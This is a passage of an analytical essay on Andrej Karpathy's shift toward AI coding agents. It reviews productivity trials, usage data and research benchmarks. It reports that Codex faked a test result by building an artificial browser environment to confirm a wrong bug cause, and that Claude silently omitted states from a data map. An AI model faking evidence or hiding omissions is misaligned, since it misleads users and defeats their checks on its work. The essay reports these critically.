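Critics said that Karpathy had reinvented automated tuning. Every training program has hyperparameters, which are settings chosen in advance, such as the batch size, and software has long been able to search for good values. In the forum thread *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* (hopechong, 2026), one user argued that Bayesian optimisation would have found most of the changes much faster. That method uses earlier results to predict which settings to test next, and it needs no language model.

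Karpathy called the criticism "wrong and short-sighted", because an agent can rewrite any part of the code and learn from its earlier experiments. But according to *Any human endeavor that can be objectively verified*, he had conceded that many of the changes tuned existing settings, and had said that models seemed "cagy" and "scared" when a problem was too open-ended.

His best answer came from the second round, in which the agent added two new features to the network. A "smear gate" mixes a little of the previous token into each token, and a "backout" connection removes some of an earlier layer's output near the end. "These are not just hyperparameters, they are new PyTorch code," he wrote. This answers the claim that the agent only adjusted numbers, since an ordinary tuner can only choose among the options it is given.

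The agent's code was new to nanochat, but it adapted published methods. Karpathy had told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, the project from which he had earlier borrowed nanochat's optimizer. Adapting these methods was still an advance on October, when he had complained that models knew such methods but couldn't fit them to his repository. Prime Intellect found a similar limit on originality in about 10,000 runs on a related challenge. Its agents were very good at searching settings and combining methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed human records to keep improving.

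Autoresearch provides even less evidence about new code that has no score. Nobody measured whether the agent's additions were short, clear or suitable for students, which is what Karpathy had cared about in October. A better score didn't establish that the additions were correct, either. Later changes listed by RepoPilot fixed how nanochat sets the starting values for both new features, but the record had fallen before those fixes. Karpathy acknowledged the limit on *No Priors*: "If you can't evaluate, then you can't auto-research it."

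### Anthropic and the map

In the same interview, host Sarah Guo asked why he wasn't doing this work at a leading AI company. He replied that employees have a large financial stake in their company and feel pressure about what they say, but that an outsider's judgement starts to drift because the companies' work is hidden. He was open to joining one for a while, and in May he joined Anthropic. His reversal came before the move, so the job can't explain it, but any praise he has given Claude since then is for his employer's product.

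One such case came in late November 2026, when he used Claude Code with Opus 5.5 to build an interactive map of the United States in the style of the strategy game *Civilization*. The project took seven hours and combined 31 public data sources, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Superstar Andrej Karpathy Lets Claude Write 45,000 Lines of Code* (2026). The agent had to fit data with different formats and boundaries onto one grid of 25-kilometre hexagons. O'Shei thinks this work would normally take weeks (*Coding agents compress messy ETL into a single shift*, 2026). Claude wrote 45,000 lines, more than five times the length of nanochat, which Karpathy had spent over a month writing. It averaged more than 100 lines a minute, so he can't have read them closely as they appeared.

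Karpathy pointed out that Claude had dropped a few states and territories without saying so. O'Shei adds that it would be hard to check every county's figures against the government's originals. A missing state is much easier to catch. A short test could have compared the map with a list of states and territories, but someone would have had to think to ask for it.

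## What do trials, usage data and other programmers show?

Karpathy described how much more he could do with agents, but he didn't time himself. METR timed programmers in two trials, the first in early 2025.

### METR's two trials

The first trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), covered 16 developers and 246 tasks from mature projects that the developers had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor.

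With AI, the tasks took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20%. On his blog, Willison lists some likely causes from the paper. The repositories averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers lost more time on the issues they knew best. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Karpathy was in a similar position with nanochat that October, since he knew the code far better than any model did.

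Willison blamed the learning curve, because 56% of the developers had never used Cursor and the one person with more than 50 hours of practice got faster. Nate Rush, who co-wrote the paper, replied that earlier studies had found speed-ups among people with no more experience than these developers.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI made the returning developers 18% faster and the new ones 4% faster. The intervals run from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning developers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new ones, so AI may have had no effect on either group.

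METR calls this very weak evidence of how much the benefit has grown, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One said they avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. The missing people and tasks are likely to be those that gain most from AI, so the true speed-up is probably larger than the estimates.

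Time per task is also a less useful measure once a developer runs several agents. Someone who starts an agent on one job and works on another while it runs may finish both sooner, even if each job takes longer.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and found a 6% speed-up overall. The speed-up was 12% for tasks on which the developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing from the data and would have shown gains as large as those of the biggest gainers in it, which raised the estimate to 20%. The calculation deliberately favours a high estimate, but the result is still far below the tenfold gain that Karpathy imagined in December.

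Neither trial tested Karpathy's ranking, because both compared work with AI to work without it. Developers who were allowed AI could use completions, chat or an agent. The first trial provides especially little evidence about agents that work alone. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), the trial's agent had limited capabilities and the developers used it interactively.

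### Agents against older tools

A much larger trial tested autocomplete with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that productivity rose by 26% on average, but mostly among junior developers. Senior developers who knew their code base gained little or nothing. Karpathy is a very senior programmer, so the trial doesn't support his preference, though it didn't measure control over the exact code, which is what he liked about autocomplete.

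*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared an agent directly with an older kind of assistant. In April and May 2025, twenty students who regularly used GitHub Copilot spent 40 minutes working with it and 40 with OpenHands, an agent none of them had tried. The researchers chose tasks that existing agents failed to solve alone, including fixing bugs in real repositories and collecting data from the web.

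The students solved 25% of the tasks with Copilot and 60% with the agent. A correct solution took 25.1 minutes of their time with Copilot and 12.5 with the agent. The agent's own working time brought its total to 27.9 minutes, so it freed some of the students' time but did not produce correct solutions sooner. Most of the students understood Copilot's output better, and they tended to prefer Copilot for future work. One asked the agent whether its code could be simpler, adding, "I did not expect 10 files to be created".

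The Copilot condition mostly tested chat, because the students pasted the task into the chat panel instead of using completions. Three of the four authors work for All Hands AI, which makes OpenHands.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested Karpathy's other argument for writing code by hand, that it leads to understanding. They asked 54 computer science students to build a variation of tic-tac-toe as a web page. One group had an agent that edited their files. The other had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so these students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, an old model by then.

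The agent group finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. When everyone then had to add features without the agent, the agent group did slightly better, but only because they started with more complete programs. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the chatbot did better. Understanding was lowest among people who pasted in the instructions and accepted edits automatically. This suggests that careful reading may help people understand their code, although careful people may also have understood more to begin with.

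These experiments used students and small tasks. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026, using Microsoft's records of who had adopted which tool. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier and compared what the two did next. One measure was commits, the changes a developer saves to a project's history.

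Adopting autocomplete raised commits by 40%. Adding supervised agents, which work alongside the developer, brought the total increase to 140%, and adding unsupervised agents, which work alone, brought it to 180%. A developer who made 100 commits a month without AI would make about 140 with autocomplete, 240 with supervised agents as well, and 280 with all three. Supervised agents added the most, and unsupervised agents added comparatively little.

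This is the best evidence that agents beat autocomplete, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the type of tool. The autocomplete in the study resembled Copilot at its launch, while the agents ran on newer models, so some of the difference must come from better models. Developers also weren't randomly assigned tools, and some might adopt an agent because they're about to start a big project. The researchers tried to rule this out by checking for earlier differences between the groups and by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI.

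The gains also shrink on the way to finished software. The 180% increase in commits came with only 30% more releases, meaning versions that developers publish for people to use. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work of reviewing and releasing code, which AI's output can't easily replace. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. As a simplified example, suppose code *A* and human effort *H* matter equally and both start at 1. Output is then

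*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

where the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. With unlimited code, it rises by only 26%.

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, give a less favourable picture of the step up to agents. They looked at open-source projects before and after an agent's first pull request (a proposed change that others review). In 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI tools, commits rose by 36%. In 117 projects that already used an AI editor such as Cursor, commits rose by 3%, but given the standard error, the true change could be anywhere from a fall of about 14% to a rise of about 23%. In both groups, automatic checks gave roughly 18% more warnings, and a measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by about 39%.

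The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Demirer and colleagues counted everything a developer did, while Agarwal and colleagues counted the work on one project. Most of the projects also adopted agents between April and July 2025, and the data end in November, just as the models that Karpathy credits were coming out. AI editors offer more than autocomplete, since Cursor already had chat and an agent. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) describes an earlier study in which projects that adopted Cursor sped up briefly but had a lasting 41% rise in complexity. The clutter that Karpathy complained about is therefore common and not limited to fully autonomous agents.

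Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago found more encouraging results by comparing 24 organisations that had Cursor with 8 that didn't. After Cursor made its agent the default way to generate code, the organisations with Cursor merged 39% more code changes a week, according to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*. The comparison group is small, but the change in default comes closer to isolating the effect of the tool than most of the other evidence does.

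### What Cursor's figures count

Cursor's users have moved towards agents, as Karpathy did. In March 2025 the company had about 2.5 tab-completion users for every agent user. By February 2026, according to its chief executive, Truell, it had two agent users for every tab user. Latent Space's *Cursor's Third Era* cited this shift as evidence for a view already common in Silicon Valley, that "the IDE is Dead" (an IDE is the editor in which programmers write and test code).

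These figures count people, so someone who tries an agent once counts as much as someone who runs agents all day. Usage is very uneven. Cursor reports that the most active 10% of its users consumed nearly two-thirds of all tokens over four weeks in 2026. Running parallel agents, one of the later steps in Karpathy's February scheme, was normal for heavy users but unusual for the rest. In the most active group, 86.6% started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users just above the middle.

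Counting requests overstates how often programmers ask for help, because an agent makes most of its own requests. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues) examined a week of records from 3.2 million users of Copilot's agent in June 2026. The agent's own loop started 87% of the calls to a model, and users' messages started the rest. Autocomplete has the same problem, since an editor can request a suggestion whenever the programmer pauses, whether or not they want one.

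None of this shows that the agents' work was useful. Cursor sells agents and decides how prominently they appear in its editor, so some people may have switched because the product steered them there. The share of work that projects accept is a better sign of usefulness. For agents that run on Cursor's servers, about a third of conversations with a single message led to a pull request, and projects merged 67% of those. Of conversations with 12 or more messages, over four-fifths led to one, and projects merged 59% of those. So roughly 22% of the shortest conversations ended in accepted code, compared with at least 47% of the longest. People may persist longer with work they care about, but the figures fit Karpathy's view that agents still need direction.

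### A turning point in November?

Karpathy dated the change to December, and other experienced programmers gave a similar date. In *November Inflection* (2026), the software engineer Martin Fowler calls the release of Opus 4.5, used through Claude Code, a key moment. He quotes the programmer Adam Tornhill, who stopped writing code by hand in late 2025 after almost four decades. Fowler adds that the Christmas break gave busy people time to try the new models. This may help explain why Karpathy and many others changed their minds within weeks of each other, although the models had been improving all year.

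Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, says that coding agents went from "often-work to mostly-work" in November. Before that, he suggests, people had to spend most of their time fixing the agents' stupid mistakes. He also admits he got over-excited that winter. He had an agent write a version of JavaScript in Python that ran in a browser, and later called it buggy, slow and insecure. Nobody needed it, and he has quietly retired several other projects from the same holiday. Because agents make it easy to build things that aren't worth building, commits can rise much faster than useful software.

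Usage changed more slowly than these accounts suggest. In *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, Melas-Kyriazi reports on a study by Cursor and Sarkar of 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026. Messages per user rose by 44%. People first gave the better models more work of the same difficulty, and began to set harder tasks only after four to six weeks. The number of complex messages rose by 68% over the period, mostly in the last six weeks, well after the December change Karpathy described. Apparently, programmers needed time to find out what the models could do, and companies needed time to reorganise.

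### Letting tests replace the reader

The programmer Dan Luu became a heavy user of agents after one deceived him. In *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*, he describes asking Codex in 2025 to find the change that had introduced a bug. Codex named several wrong changes, then a plausible one, and said that a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for a video, which showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. When he tried to reproduce the bug himself, he found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to fake the result.

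Luu jokes that his reaction was to wonder, "how can I get more of this?", but he has a serious argument. He thinks one person can now generate more code than ten people could review, and that good testing catches more bugs than review anyway. He spent a decade at Centaur, a chip company that didn't review code by default. About 1,000 machines ran tests day and night for some 20 designers and 20 test engineers, and most of them generated new tests at random. By his account, the company shipped fewer than one serious user-visible bug a year.

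The fake video is a good reason to use this approach, as long as the agent doesn't control the evidence. Codex wrote the test, ran it and recorded the result, so the test was no more reliable than Codex. A random test generator that someone else maintains is much harder for an agent to cheat. But Luu is talking about bugs, and tests like Centaur's would not have caught the redundant gradient averaging in nanochat.

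Strong tests are easiest to get when a program already exists, because the existing program shows what the new version should do. Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, to Rust in July 2026 was this kind of job, as were the Ladybird port and Karpathy's tokenizer. A port can be very large and still leave little doubt about what counts as correct, so it is impressive evidence of how much work agents can do but weaker evidence about new designs.

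### Choosing experiments

Research is a harder test of novelty. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) describes eight open-ended AI research tasks, kept unpublished so that models can't learn them in training. The model being tested receives a problem, decides which experiments to run and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, writes the code. Each attempt stops after 40 hours of H100 GPU time or 120 hours of elapsed time.

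The score measures how much less computing a model needs to match an expert, so a model that needs half as much has a multiplier of 2. The makers recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and compared models with the best expert attempt on each task. Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. This is progress, because choosing experiments was the weak point of Karpathy's team of agents in February.

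The benchmark also offers evidence on whether something changed in late 2025. The best multiplier had been doubling about every 14 months, but since December 2025 it has doubled every three months. The models' final scores have doubled steadily, every 14.6 months. These trends can both occur if experts improve slowly with extra computing, because a small gain in score then corresponds to a lot of computing time. The change that Karpathy noticed may also have come from steady progress.

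TasteVal doesn't settle Karpathy's October complaint, because it deliberately doesn't test the ability to write unusual code. It also gives models the research problem and a score. When models have to propose the research themselves, they do worse. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 in four fields and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on specific approaches. A good idea that nobody happened to publish would count against a model, so the test partly measures how well models predict what researchers will do, including what is fashionable among them.
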